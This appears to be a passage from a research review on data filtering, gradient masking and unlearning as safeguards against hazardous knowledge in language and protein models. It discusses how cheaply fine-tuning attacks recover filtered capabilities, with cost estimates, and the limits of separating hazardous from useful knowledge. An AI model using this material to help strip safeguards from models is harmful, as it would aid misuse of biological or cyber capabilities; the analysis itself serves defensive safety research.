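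O'Brien and colleagues compared an unfiltered model with versions trained under a strong and a weak filter. Training had a long first phase on 500 billion tokens of web text and a short second phase on 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. The strong filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the keyword list caught, which was 8.4 per cent of documents in the first phase and 9.4 per cent in the second. The weak filter did the same in the first phase but used the classifier in the second, where it dropped 5.0 per cent. The keyword list therefore did most of the filtering for both models, and much of what it removed was harmless. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the *Deep Ignorance* filtering catches 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, 44 per cent of the documents it drops are hazardous.

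Many WMDP questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology part. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options together, and compared the probability it assigned to each. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version they scored below the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, produced even lower scores. Filtering did not measurably reduce general ability.

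The retraining attack used two passes through the WMDP biology documents, about 305 million tokens in 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the post-training safeguards did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same tenfold advantage for filtering over defences added after training.

In a second test, O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models in the same way on Wikipedia text, which has nothing to do with biological weapons. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, much as harmless fine-tuning can accidentally undo unlearning. The filtered models' scores did not change. If those models had held suppressed knowledge of biological weapons, some of it should have come back, so this is good evidence that they had little or none.

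O'Brien and colleagues are less sure that the resistance is enough. They concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands, and the extra steps cost very little. Their tests also covered only biology, used models that were weak for their size and had no training as assistants, and may have missed a better attack.

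O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering works for everything a developer might want to remove. Models trained without toxic text do not consistently resist harmful retraining better than others, and some are easier to manipulate with prompts. They suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small number of documents, and fails on general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which need no particular facts. This distinction is plausible, but a capability such as writing attack software probably falls between the two.

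### Filtering single tokens

Filtering out whole documents discards harmless text when only one paragraph is hazardous, and it misses hazardous sentences in documents that otherwise look harmless. Models can learn from such fragments. OpenAI trained GPT-2, one of its early models, on English documents, and the model picked up some basic French from the occasional quoted phrase.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to show any dangerous capability, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in, while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

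The hard part is labelling, because nobody has a large collection of text with every medical token marked. Rathi and Radford got their labels from the activations of another model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. A sparse autoencoder splits these activations into thousands of features, and a language model describes what each feature responds to. About 600 of the features were medical. A token counts as medical if it strongly activates at least two of these, and the label then spreads to neighbouring tokens that activate any of them, so that it covers all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. This method is too slow for an entire training set, so Rathi and Radford used it to label a sample, then trained a much smaller classifier on that sample. The classifier reads each token with the text on both sides of it.

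They then tried two ways of using the labels. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also skips that training, and it replaces the tokens with a placeholder so the model never sees them. Removal breaks up sentences but keeps out more medical knowledge.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, token-filtered and document-filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. Their scores on non-medical subjects held steady, except for a slight drop in biology after token filtering. In free-form answers to common health questions, token filtering cut correctness at least tenfold, and one model's answer included the claim that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

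The best-known number in the paper is a compute slowdown. Let C be the compute used to train a filtered model and L its loss on medical text. From a series of unfiltered models, Rathi and Radford estimate C₀(L), the compute at which unfiltered training reaches the same loss. Then

slowdown = C / C₀(L)

At 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. The token-filtered model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Such a model would have about 20 million weights, because compute in this kind of training grows roughly with the square of the number of weights. No model in the series was that small, so the exact slowdown seems to depend on extending the curve past its last measured point. The trend is more secure, because the slowdown grew with model size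 for both kinds of filtering.

The slowdown measures how little medicine the model learned in pretraining, not how much training an attacker would need to add that knowledge. An attacker starts with a model that has already learned English, biology and chemistry, and trains it only on medical text, which teaches medicine far faster than general web text does.

Rathi and Radford tested this separately by fine-tuning their models on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until the models predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. For models with 1.8 billion weights, document filtering required 1.5 times as much text as RMU, loss masking 3 times as much, and token removal 13 times as much. Token removal was therefore only about nine times as effective as document filtering against an attacker, compared with more than 200 times as effective on the slowdown.

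Glarou and Jaggi ran a similar comparison. The table shows how many millions of PubMed tokens each model needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Weights (millions) | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
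| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

These amounts are tiny, since a hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel and the largest model had already been trained on some 20 billion. Token filtering helped here too, but only by a factor of about two.

One filtered model caught up after a hundred thousand tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 300 million, but the two tests measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, but it needs facts to answer questions about virology. The models and subjects also differ, and we would need to run both tests on the same model to tell how much each difference matters.

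The last column of the table shows that a developer can go beyond filtering. Glarou and Jaggi reused the most medical of the documents that their filter had removed, taking one step of gradient ascent on them after every 50 ordinary training steps. The effect grew with model size, even though they used a gentler setting for the largest model. It partly wore off when they continued the attack well past the catch-up point, where the suppressed models were no worse on medical questions than the token-filtered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tried a similar idea, adding documents full of false biology to the training data, but found no convincing gain over filtering alone. Training on the false documents often raised the models' WMDP scores.

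All these filters depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text and training a larger model, which can learn the wanted subjects from what is left, but the model will perform somewhat worse across the board. Rathi and Radford also warn that the favourable trend with model size could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses. The labels also mark text about medicine, which may not be the text that makes a model good at medicine. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists this as an open problem for hazardous subjects generally, since research has not established which training content produces which capabilities.

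### Confining what the filter misses

Shilov and colleagues designed selective gradient masking for cases where the labels identifying hazardous text are unreliable. The developer still trains the model on the hazardous text but directs what it learns into parameters that are easy to remove afterwards.

1. Before training starts, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In a test on Wikipedia, this was one of 32 attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) and 64 of 4,096 units in the MLP module.
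2. The developer sorts the training text into three groups: clearly hazardous, clearly harmless and unsorted.
3. On clearly hazardous text, the training program computes the gradients as usual, then sets them to zero for every weight outside the reserved part. Only the reserved weights learn from the text.
4. On clearly harmless text, the program switches the reserved part off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it.
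5. On unsorted text, the program trains all the weights in the ordinary way.
6. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

A hazardous document that the classifier misses goes into the unsorted group, so training on it can change any part of the model. In practice, it mostly changes the reserved weights. These have already learned much about the subject from the labelled documents, so they already handle such text, and further learning about it tends to collect there. An earlier paper on the same family of methods conjectured this effect and called it absorption.

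Shilov and colleagues tested how unlabelled text changed the reserved weights in a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. Spanish text produced much larger relative changes in those weights than English text did. English text produced larger relative changes in the ordinary weights, but this difference was weaker, too weak to explain how well the method worked. They suspect that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

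They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the model. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was about 0.7 per cent. If a data filter missed the same text, the leakage would be 100 per cent by definition, because the model would train on all of it. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, though all of these models are tiny by commercial standards.

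The Wikipedia test aimed to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights. The labelling errors in this test were real, because each article got a single topic label and articles about medicine or chemistry contained plenty of biology that nobody had marked. Shilov and colleagues compared their method, selective gradient masking, with a weak filter that removed only the biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Their method left the model worse at biology than either filter did, but better at the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. It also withstood retraining as long as the strict filter. It needed 5 or 6 per cent more compute to reach the same general ability.

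These results rest entirely on prediction loss, because the models were too small for tests such as WMDP. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method, which uses removable modules, on models of up to 5 billion weights and on more realistic subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. Deleting a module gave results close to data filtering, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects again widened with model size.

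### A filter that came off for eighty dollars

All the studies so far compare filtering with weaker defences. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), which measures how much it takes to undo filtering. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model is trained to fill in hidden letters, and in doing so learns a good deal about how proteins work. Such models help to design medicines and could also help to design pathogens. Their developers usually release the weights and have preferred data filtering as a safeguard.

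Maiwald and colleagues trained ESM-2 models, a widely used design, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Each model trained for 150,000 steps, about 315 billion tokens, on data drawn from a public collection of nearly 50 million protein sequences. Some models got the full collection. For others, the researchers filtered out viral proteins. The narrowest filter removed only proteins of human-infecting viruses (0.1 per cent of the collection), and the broadest removed all viral proteins and anything closely resembling them (4.8 per cent). Taxonomic databases record which proteins are viral, so the labels were much better than any web-text classifier could provide.

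They tested the models on three tasks: filling in hidden letters, predicting how mutations change a protein's behaviour, and predicting which parts of the folded chain touch. The filter worked by these measures, since the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on others. The gap on viral proteins widened with model size, because the unfiltered models improved faster. When models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the one trained without viral data improved 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered one at predicting mutation effects in viral proteins, and 99 per cent as much in other proteins.

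Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had withheld, and tested them on separate ones. They counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The most expensive recovery was for the model with 3 billion weights, on the task of filling in hidden letters. It took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a standard graphics processor for AI work, which they price at 47 to 79 US dollars. The average score for mutation effects recovered sooner. For the model with 650 million weights, the same calculation gives about 15 dollars for the hidden-letter task. Recovery used at most 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.4 per cent of the pretraining amount, and slightly reduced performance on other proteins.

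Recovery therefore takes more training as models get larger, and Maiwald and colleagues think this could become a real obstacle for much larger models. They had expected the opposite because larger models learn more from each example. Larger models did learn more, but filtering also left them further behind, and this second effect was stronger. Rathi and Radford, however, found that larger models need a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover. The disagreement may come partly from the amount of pretraining text. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, which makes any fixed amount of fine-tuning a smaller share of pretraining compute. In Glarou and Jaggi's table, the amount of text needed to recover after document filtering barely changes with model size, so the trend in language models is still unclear.

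The protein study has several weaknesses. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and for less than a third as long as the original ESM-2. Longer training would probably have increased the filter's effect, because the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when training stopped. ESM-2 is relatively poor at viral proteins even without a filter. Most of the performance lost to filtering was on a single family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models handled best. The tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and nobody has yet worked out how the two are related. Cheaper attacks than fine-tuning may exist, so 80 dollars is better read as an upper limit on the cost of attacking these models.

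These results do not support the premise of cheap recovery as it applies to unlearning, because the filtered models had never seen the viral proteins and the fine-tuning taught them something new. The models met the standard of robust removal about as well as any model can, but this made little practical difference, because teaching a model without the knowledge cost less than a pair of shoes. This is a clear example of what Rosati and colleagues had argued, that the absence of information from a model does not guarantee slow recovery.

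### Whether the attacker lacks data or computing

Retraining the *Deep Ignorance* models did not take much computing either. The runs took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run would cost about $50, and that an attacker with a suitable set of documents could undo the filter for less than $100. They treat 10,000 training steps as enough to restore the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resisted an attack of that length. But even ten times as much training would cost only about $500 at the same rate.

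O'Brien and colleagues expect the documents to be the harder part. Li and colleagues reported spending over $200,000 on the WMDP benchmark and its text collections, which deliberately cover mild material. Someone who wanted to teach a model about actual weapons would need rarer expertise to recognise the right text, and might have to write some of it.

The figure of 200,000 dollars overstates what an attacker would pay, because it includes the cost of the benchmark's questions, which an attacker doesn't need. O'Brien and colleagues put the cost of the text alone at "potentially tens of thousands of dollars", which would still be hundreds of times the cost of the computing.

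The protein study fits this explanation. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so the attacker's data costs little, and undoing the filtering was cheap. Maiwald and colleagues therefore left the cost of finding and preparing the sequences out of their estimate, but they note that it may matter for other kinds of data. When they withheld data on only some viral families, the models got worse mostly at those families. A model apparently needs data on a family to become good at it, which is an argument for controlling the data itself.

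Other results in the same study count against it. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model with 3 billion weights on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its predictions for mutations in viral proteins then improved enough to close 63 per cent of the gap to the original unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and so kept a lead, but the filtered model had evidently regained some of the missing skill without seeing any of the data that had been filtered out.

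Hazardous text may also be less scarce than assumed, because filtering can only remove text that was in the training data, and for most language models that text comes from the open web. An attacker who wants the filtered text therefore needs the expertise to recognise and sort it, but not access to secrets. A developer's filter does much of the same sorting. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but held back the documents the filter had caught, as a precaution.

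Getting suitable data is probably a bigger obstacle for an attacker than getting computing power, but how big an obstacle depends on the attacker's expertise. An amateur may be unable to tell a useful virology paper from a useless one, but a laboratory with its own virologists can. O'Brien and colleagues say that researchers don't yet understand well how the effort put into a set of documents relates to its effect in retraining, and none of these studies measures this. Researchers could measure it with a harmless subject such as medicine, by retraining a filtered model on collections that took different amounts of work to assemble.

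### What developers disclose

O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all publicly mentioned efforts to filter hazardous material out of their training data. None of the companies had given precise details of what they filtered, how they did it, how much they removed or how they checked the result.

The most informative company document is *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which describes how Anthropic used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 per cent relative to the random baseline, which seems to mean that the model lost a third of its lead over guessing, while useful capabilities held up. The drop is much smaller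 than the one O'Brien and colleagues found on WMDP, but the tests and filters differ, so the two results are hard to compare.

Developers of biological models have been more specific, perhaps because their categories are easier to state. The training data of Evo 2, a model that reads genomes, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The training data of ESM3-open, a later relative of ESM-2, excludes a large set of viral proteins. Because these exclusions are specific, outsiders can test how well they work. Scale, an AI data company that worked with several universities and research centres, reports that hazardous knowledge may persist in Evo 2's hidden layers despite the filter, and that common techniques can recover it. Other researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on the excluded genomes and improved some of its dual-use capabilities. But Maiwald and colleagues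 point out that there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so nobody knows how much the filter had removed.

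## Whether hazardous knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge

A developer who filters training data or edits a trained model has to decide what knowledge to remove and what to keep. According to the entanglement premise, every such division fails because the hazardous knowledge is also the useful knowledge. The medical experiments suggest that this is too strong, since Rathi and Radford's models lost most of their medical knowledge but kept nearly all their knowledge of biology. But "entanglement" refers to several different problems, and a technique that solves one may not help with another.

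### Three kinds of entanglement

Some knowledge is entangled only inside the network. In Sondej and Yang's France example, unlearning one country's capital also weakened the model's knowledge of another's. A person can easily know one capital without the other, but the model uses much of the same machinery for both. We will call this shared structure.

Neighbouring fields can also share facts. A vaccine designer needs to know how a virus enters a cell, and so does someone who wants to make the virus more infectious. Removing that fact from a model stops it from helping either of them, even if the network stored the fact separately from other knowledge.

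Finally, a single skill can have good and bad uses. A programmer looks for a software flaw in much the same way whether she plans to repair it or exploit it. Someone who understands what frightened people need to hear can comfort or manipulate them. The difference is in the person's purpose, so a model with these skills contains no separate harmful knowledge for a developer to remove.

Better training and unlearning methods can reduce the structure that hazardous and useful knowledge share. They can also separate the facts of two fields more precisely, although the model still can't do useful work that depended on the removed facts. They can't help when harmful and beneficial uses rely on the same skill, because even perfect removal of that skill prevents both.

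### Pulling biology apart from other subjects

Researchers have long suspected that shared structure makes unlearning more damaging, but they had tested this only indirectly, by varying the data or the unlearning method on the same model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the model instead. They trained six models, each with 254 million weights, on the same 3.7 billion or so tokens of English Wikipedia text, 3.7 per cent of which came from biology articles.

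The six models differed in how much of their training used selective gradient masking, a technique from Shilov and colleagues that steers knowledge of one subject into a reserved part of the network. One model was trained without masking, four with it for the last 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of training, and one with it throughout. Wybitul and colleagues used masking only to push biology and the other subjects apart, and never deleted the reserved part.

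To check that this had worked, they ran held-out articles through each model, averaged the final layer's activations for each article, and measured how far the biology articles were from the rest. The gap widened with more masking on all three measures they used. Most of the change came between 40 and 60 per cent masking, so the suite in effect consists of three more entangled models and three less entangled ones.

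They then applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- RMU;
- weighted gradient ascent, a variant of gradient ascent that starts with the tokens the model predicts most confidently, while continuing ordinary training on the retain set;
- weight divergence regularisation, which trains on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as it can from their original values.

A fair comparison has to hold the amount of forgetting fixed, since a model that forgets less will also be damaged less. Wybitul and colleagues therefore compared how much the loss on other subjects had risen by the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, meaning the model gave the correct next token about a third less probability than before. Under weighted gradient ascent and RMU, the loss on other subjects rose about a quarter as much in the least entangled models as in the ordinary model. Under weight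 divergence regularisation, it rose only 1.3 times as much in the ordinary model as in the least entangled models, and the error bars overlap, so that difference may be noise.

The result is clearest for weighted gradient ascent, where the models fall into the same two groups as on the entanglement measures. RMU did so little damage to any of the models that a fourfold reduction hardly matters, and the model with 20 per cent masking did about as well as the least entangled ones. Wybitul and colleagues also concede that masking may change more than entanglement. Masking concentrates biology knowledge in a small set of weights, which could make it easier to remove even if its overlap with other subjects stayed the same.

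The unlearning harmed performance in medicine, chemistry and earth science more than in distant subjects. The unlearning methods used no examples from these neighbouring fields, so nothing in the training protected them. The less entangled models again did better under two of the methods, while the results for RMU were unclear. Masking had also separated biology from these neighbours only about two-thirds as much as from everything else, probably because articles on medicine and chemistry contain much biology. Better training can improve how the network stores that material, but medical articles would still need the biology they contain.

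The experiment shows that a developer can make unlearning less damaging by changing how the model trains. It doesn't show that the forgetting lasts, because Wybitul and colleagues did not retrain the models after unlearning. RMU in particular has done badly in tests that included retraining.

### Connections between facts

A fact with many connections to other facts might be harder to remove than an isolated one. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) tested this with a framework called SKEB. The framework measures connections between facts in written sources, which may not match how those facts overlap inside a model. For the Harry Potter books, it linked 1,296 characters, places and other entities by how often they appear in the same chapters. For United States senators from 2000 to 2010, it linked 1,550 entities using Wikipedia articles.

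Each question to the model then got an entanglement score:

score = sum of f(n) × 0.85^h(n) over the entities n that the question names

Here f(n) is how often the question names the entity, and h(n) is the number of links between it and the nearest of a few central entities. A question that names one central character and one character two links away scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72.

Shah and colleagues asked four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights 1,200 questions on each subject, before unlearning and after each of two unlearning methods. One method retrains the model to give generic answers in place of the real ones. The other uses gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing the model's other outputs.

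Before unlearning, the models were more likely to answer correctly when the question had a high score, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After the generic-answer method, the correlations weakened to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent they became negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, so better-connected facts tended to leak less. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many others in the forget set, and that gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly.

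They also tried to show that connections cause the difference, by rewriting questions to name more, or more central, entities. This raised the share of correct answers from 11 to 69 per cent after the generic-answer method, and lowered it from 13 to 4 per cent after gradient ascent. But naming more entities also gives the model more clues, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of connections.

Other results in the study don't fit the reversal well. Before any rewriting, the gradient-ascent models answered 37 per cent of the selected high-score questions correctly and only 13 per cent of the low-score ones. Questions phrased as if they came from an authority had the highest average scores, and after gradient ascent every model answered them correctly more often than the plain versions. Even the largest negative correlation accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in recall.

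It is fairly safe to conclude that connections between facts affect what leaks and that the effect depends on the method. The study provides less evidence about how much useful knowledge is lost when hazardous knowledge is removed, because Shah and colleagues looked at connections within the subject to be forgotten. They checked that the models kept their general abilities, but did not test whether removing a well-connected fact does more damage to knowledge outside the subject.

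### A lower limit on damage in image models

The most formal support for the entanglement premise comes from work on text-to-image diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a prompt, until an image remains. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that no method can thoroughly stop such a model from drawing one thing without disturbing how it draws related things.

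Their proof looks at the model's activations at one chosen layer and one chosen step. Each prompt produces a single averaged activation, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. The prompts that produce horses form one region of that space and the prompts that produce donkeys form another, and the two may overlap. The theorem is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

- **κ** is the fraction of the target concept's region, by volume, that overlaps the regions of other concepts, after widening every region by a fixed margin. It is 0 if the target stands alone and 1 if other concepts cover it completely.
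- **ε** is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target.
- **γ** is the permitted disturbance, an upper limit on how far the edit moves the activations for prompts about other concepts, on average.
- **L** limits how sharply the model's output can respond. If an activation moves a distance d, the probability that a given concept appears changes by at most L × d.

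Suppose a prompt reliably produced a horse before the edit and now does so with probability at most ε. The probability has changed by at least 1 − ε, so the activation must have moved at least (1 − ε)/L. The edit also moves the activations of some prompts about other concepts, those in the region that overlaps with horses. If at least a fraction κ of the prompts about other concepts are in the overlap, the average movement over all prompts about other concepts is at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

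For horses in Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open-weight image model, Wang and colleagues estimate κ at 0.81 and L at 0.174. If a developer accepts a 5 per cent chance that the edited model still produces a horse, the edit must move horse activations by at least 0.95/0.174, or about 5.5. It must also move the activations for other concepts by an average of at least 0.81 × 5.5, or about 4.4. For castles, where κ is only 0.27, that minimum average is about 1.5. As long as κ is above zero, a developer can't erase a concept perfectly without disturbing others.

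The theorem depends on several conditions:

1. The limit L exists, so small movements in activations never cause sudden jumps in what the model draws.
2. Every successful edit moves every activation in the target's region by some minimum distance.
3. The edit moves nearby activations by at least as much, even when they come from prompts about something else.
4. The prompts about other concepts fall in the overlap at least a fraction κ of the time.

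Wang and colleagues tested the first condition on the unedited model by varying the prompts, and found no violations. Their figure for L is the steepest response they saw, so the true limit could be higher, which would lower the bound. They tested the second condition by measuring how far six methods moved activations when erasing the concept of horses. The third and fourth conditions appear only in the detailed proof.

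The fourth condition looks doubtful. κ measures how much of the horse region other concepts cover, but the proof depends on the share of prompts about other concepts that land in the horse region, which can be very different. The study's main vocabulary has 65 concepts, seven of which count as neighbours of the horse. If only these neighbours overlap with the horse region and prompts are spread evenly over the other concepts, at most about 11 per cent of those prompts can land in the overlap, far below 81 per cent.

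The measurements also make the bound more believable for a target's close neighbours than for all other concepts together. STEREO, an aggressive method that trains against indirect prompts, moved the activations for ponies, donkeys and deer by about 9 on average, and those for castles and cars by only 2.1. An average over many concepts, most of them unrelated to horses, could easily be below 4.4.

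Experiments provide good evidence of a trade-off between suppressing a target concept and preserving neighbouring ones. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen erasure methods on five targets. On average, no method both suppressed the target in more than 90 per cent of images and kept more than 80 per cent of the model's original accuracy on neighbouring concepts. STEREO suppressed the target in 99.8 per cent of images but kept only 18 per cent of that accuracy. TRUST, which was designed to limit such damage, suppressed the target in 94.2 per cent of images and kept 76.4 per cent of the accuracy.

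The effect of κ is less certain. STEREO kept 32 per cent of the accuracy on castle's neighbours and under 2 per cent on dog's, as the theorem predicts. But losing two-thirds of the accuracy around castle is a large loss for a concept with little overlap. For five further targets, the average over four methods fell only from 65.0 to 58.8 per cent as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83, a much smaller difference than the choice of method made.

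κ is also not a fixed property of a concept. Castle scores 0.27 in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.72 in SDXL, another image model. Even within Stable Diffusion v1.4 it varies from 0.77 to 0.20, depending on which step one looks at. If a developer could train an image model to keep its concepts further apart, as Wybitul and colleagues did with subjects in language models, the theorem would permit less damage.

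Wang and colleagues make no claim about language models, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to such models. Its definitions require a detector that can decide whether an image contains a horse. No comparable detector exists for the ability to help with a biological weapon, which might show up only over a long conversation of harmless-looking answers. A language model also produces new activations for every token, and no single layer and step represents the whole answer. Anyone who wrote new definitions would have to check the four conditions again. Wang and colleagues could not get a usable estimate of κ even for FLUX, an image model with a different design, because their measure came out near 1 for unrelated concepts too.

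The theorem also doesn't limit data filtering in any useful way, because it compares activations in one network before and after an edit. Two networks trained separately will have different activations for almost everything, whether or not either has lost anything useful. Even for edits, γ measures movement in activations, and a model can still draw good donkeys after its activation for a donkey has moved some distance.

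### Specialised virology and general biology

The main problem in virology is that hazardous and useful work rely on some of the same facts. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP to define hazardous knowledge, but some of its questions cover facts that are also useful. One is about which viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells, work well in both dividing and non-dividing cells. A researcher developing a gene therapy might need the answer as much as anyone planning harm.

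O'Brien and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they chose a test of the biology that a filtered model should keep. Of the four topics in this area on the MMLU exam, they used high-school and college biology and left out virology and medical genomics, because these overlap heavily with WMDP. They therefore treated some of the virology in an ordinary exam as too close to the hazardous material to serve as a test of harmless knowledge.

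The reported results show no apparent net loss outside biology, which is good evidence that filtering virology does not damage a model's knowledge of history or law. They are weaker evidence about the rest of biology, where one would expect any damage to appear. The medical experiments add only a little evidence, because medicine and biology are much broader subjects than the hazardous and useful sides of virology.

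Even so, virology is a favourable case for removal. Its most specialised facts matter to few researchers, and a model without them can still teach biology, explain a vaccine or summarise a medical paper. Filtered models can also still use information in the prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers of closed models could connect them to a database of dual-use knowledge when serving trusted users.

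Virology is therefore evidence against the strong form of the entanglement premise. Removing hazardous knowledge also removes some useful knowledge, but how much depends on how broadly the developer filters. A narrow filter removes little useful knowledge but leaves in more hazardous material, and widening it removes more of the knowledge that specialists use.

### Finding software flaws

Sorting facts more carefully helps less in computer security, where the main problem is that defenders and attackers need the same skill. Suppose a program reserves space for 100 characters and never checks how many the user types. A model has to recognise this mistake both to write safe code and to attack software. The work differs only afterwards, when a defender repairs the flaw and an attacker writes code to exploit it.

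Barez and colleagues warn that a model could rebuild a security exploit by combining basic programming concepts, so removing only its knowledge of how to attack software may not be enough. Defenders may also want that knowledge, since a working attack is the most convincing proof that a suspected flaw is real.

A developer can remove a model's knowledge of particular software flaws and tools, and a test such as the cybersecurity section of WMDP may show that this knowledge is gone. The test would not measure whether the model can find a new flaw in a program it has never seen. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety in cybersecurity than in virology, where more of the danger may depend on specialised knowledge.

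Barez and colleagues conclude that dual-use knowledge calls for controls that depend on context, because a security professional needs details that would be dangerous in other hands. They also point out that the model's safeguards may rely on the knowledge a developer wants to remove, since a model has to recognise an attack to refuse to assist with it.

The ability to find software flaws is largely inseparable from the ability to program, and no advance in unlearning will change that. A developer could still produce a model that can't find flaws, for instance by leaving programming out of its training. That might be sensible for a model that only helps people write letters, but a coding assistant trained this way would be useless.

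### Toxic language and the difference between knowledge and propensity

Insults and abuse require hardly any specialised knowledge. In 2025, Maini and colleagues and a second research group filtered toxic and other harmful text out of training data, trained language models on the filtered data, and then gave the models ordinary safety training.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, both groups suggested that filtering sometimes made these models easier to manipulate because a model may need to understand harmful behaviour in order to avoid it. A model trained without any examples of insults cannot clearly recognise the behaviour its safety training is meant to prevent. Computer security has a similar problem, because recognising an attack requires the same understanding as carrying one out.

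That explanation doesn't fit the virology results, where filtering worked well. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suspect that the need for bad examples applies only to propensities (general tendencies such as toxicity), not to the precise knowledge they expect filtering to remove.

The hypothesis would explain how each capability comes back. A model can't produce a missing fact about a virus from a general understanding of what the user wants, but if it has only rarely seen abuse, it still knows the words and the grammar, so a few examples may be enough to show it what to write. O'Brien and colleagues found that the models filtered by Maini's group were vulnerable to prompts containing several such examples.

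They offer this as speculation, and the evidence is too mixed to support a firmer claim. The toxicity studies used models with fewer than two billion weights and gave them safety training. The virology study used models with 6.9 billion weights and no such training. Those differences could explain part of the difference in results. A cleaner test would filter virology from one copy of a data set and toxic text from another, train the same kind of model on each, and attack both models in the same ways.

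The hypothesis is also hard to apply to skills. Finding software flaws takes some specialised knowledge, but it also takes ordinary programming skill, which a model learns from an enormous number of documents. A developer therefore needs to know how much of a capability depends on rare documents, and that will vary from one capability to the next.

### Whether removing a few pieces is enough

Barez and colleagues also object to sorting knowledge into hazardous and useful, because a capability draws on many pieces of knowledge, each of which may be harmless on its own. A developer who checks documents one by one could approve all of them and still end up with a dangerous model. Removing the harmless pieces would make the model worse at everything else that uses them.

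The objection has merit, but a developer doesn't have to remove all the knowledge that a dangerous task requires. If the task needs ten pieces of knowledge, removing one is enough, provided that the task can't succeed without it and the model has no substitute. Ideally, the developer would choose a piece that appears in few documents and has few other uses. The other nine might be ordinary chemistry and biology that the model can keep.

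This is close to the reasoning behind WMDP's choice of topics. If the reply is right, a capability can be removed with little loss of useful knowledge even when most of its parts are thoroughly entangled with that knowledge.

This reply fails when a task can be done in several ways, because the developer then has to remove a necessary piece from every one, including those nobody has thought of. Barez and colleagues warn that a model that has lost one way of making a harmful chemical might find another that is harder to detect. The reply also fails when every necessary piece is in common use, as may well be true of much attack software. And a capable model might work out the missing piece from the others.

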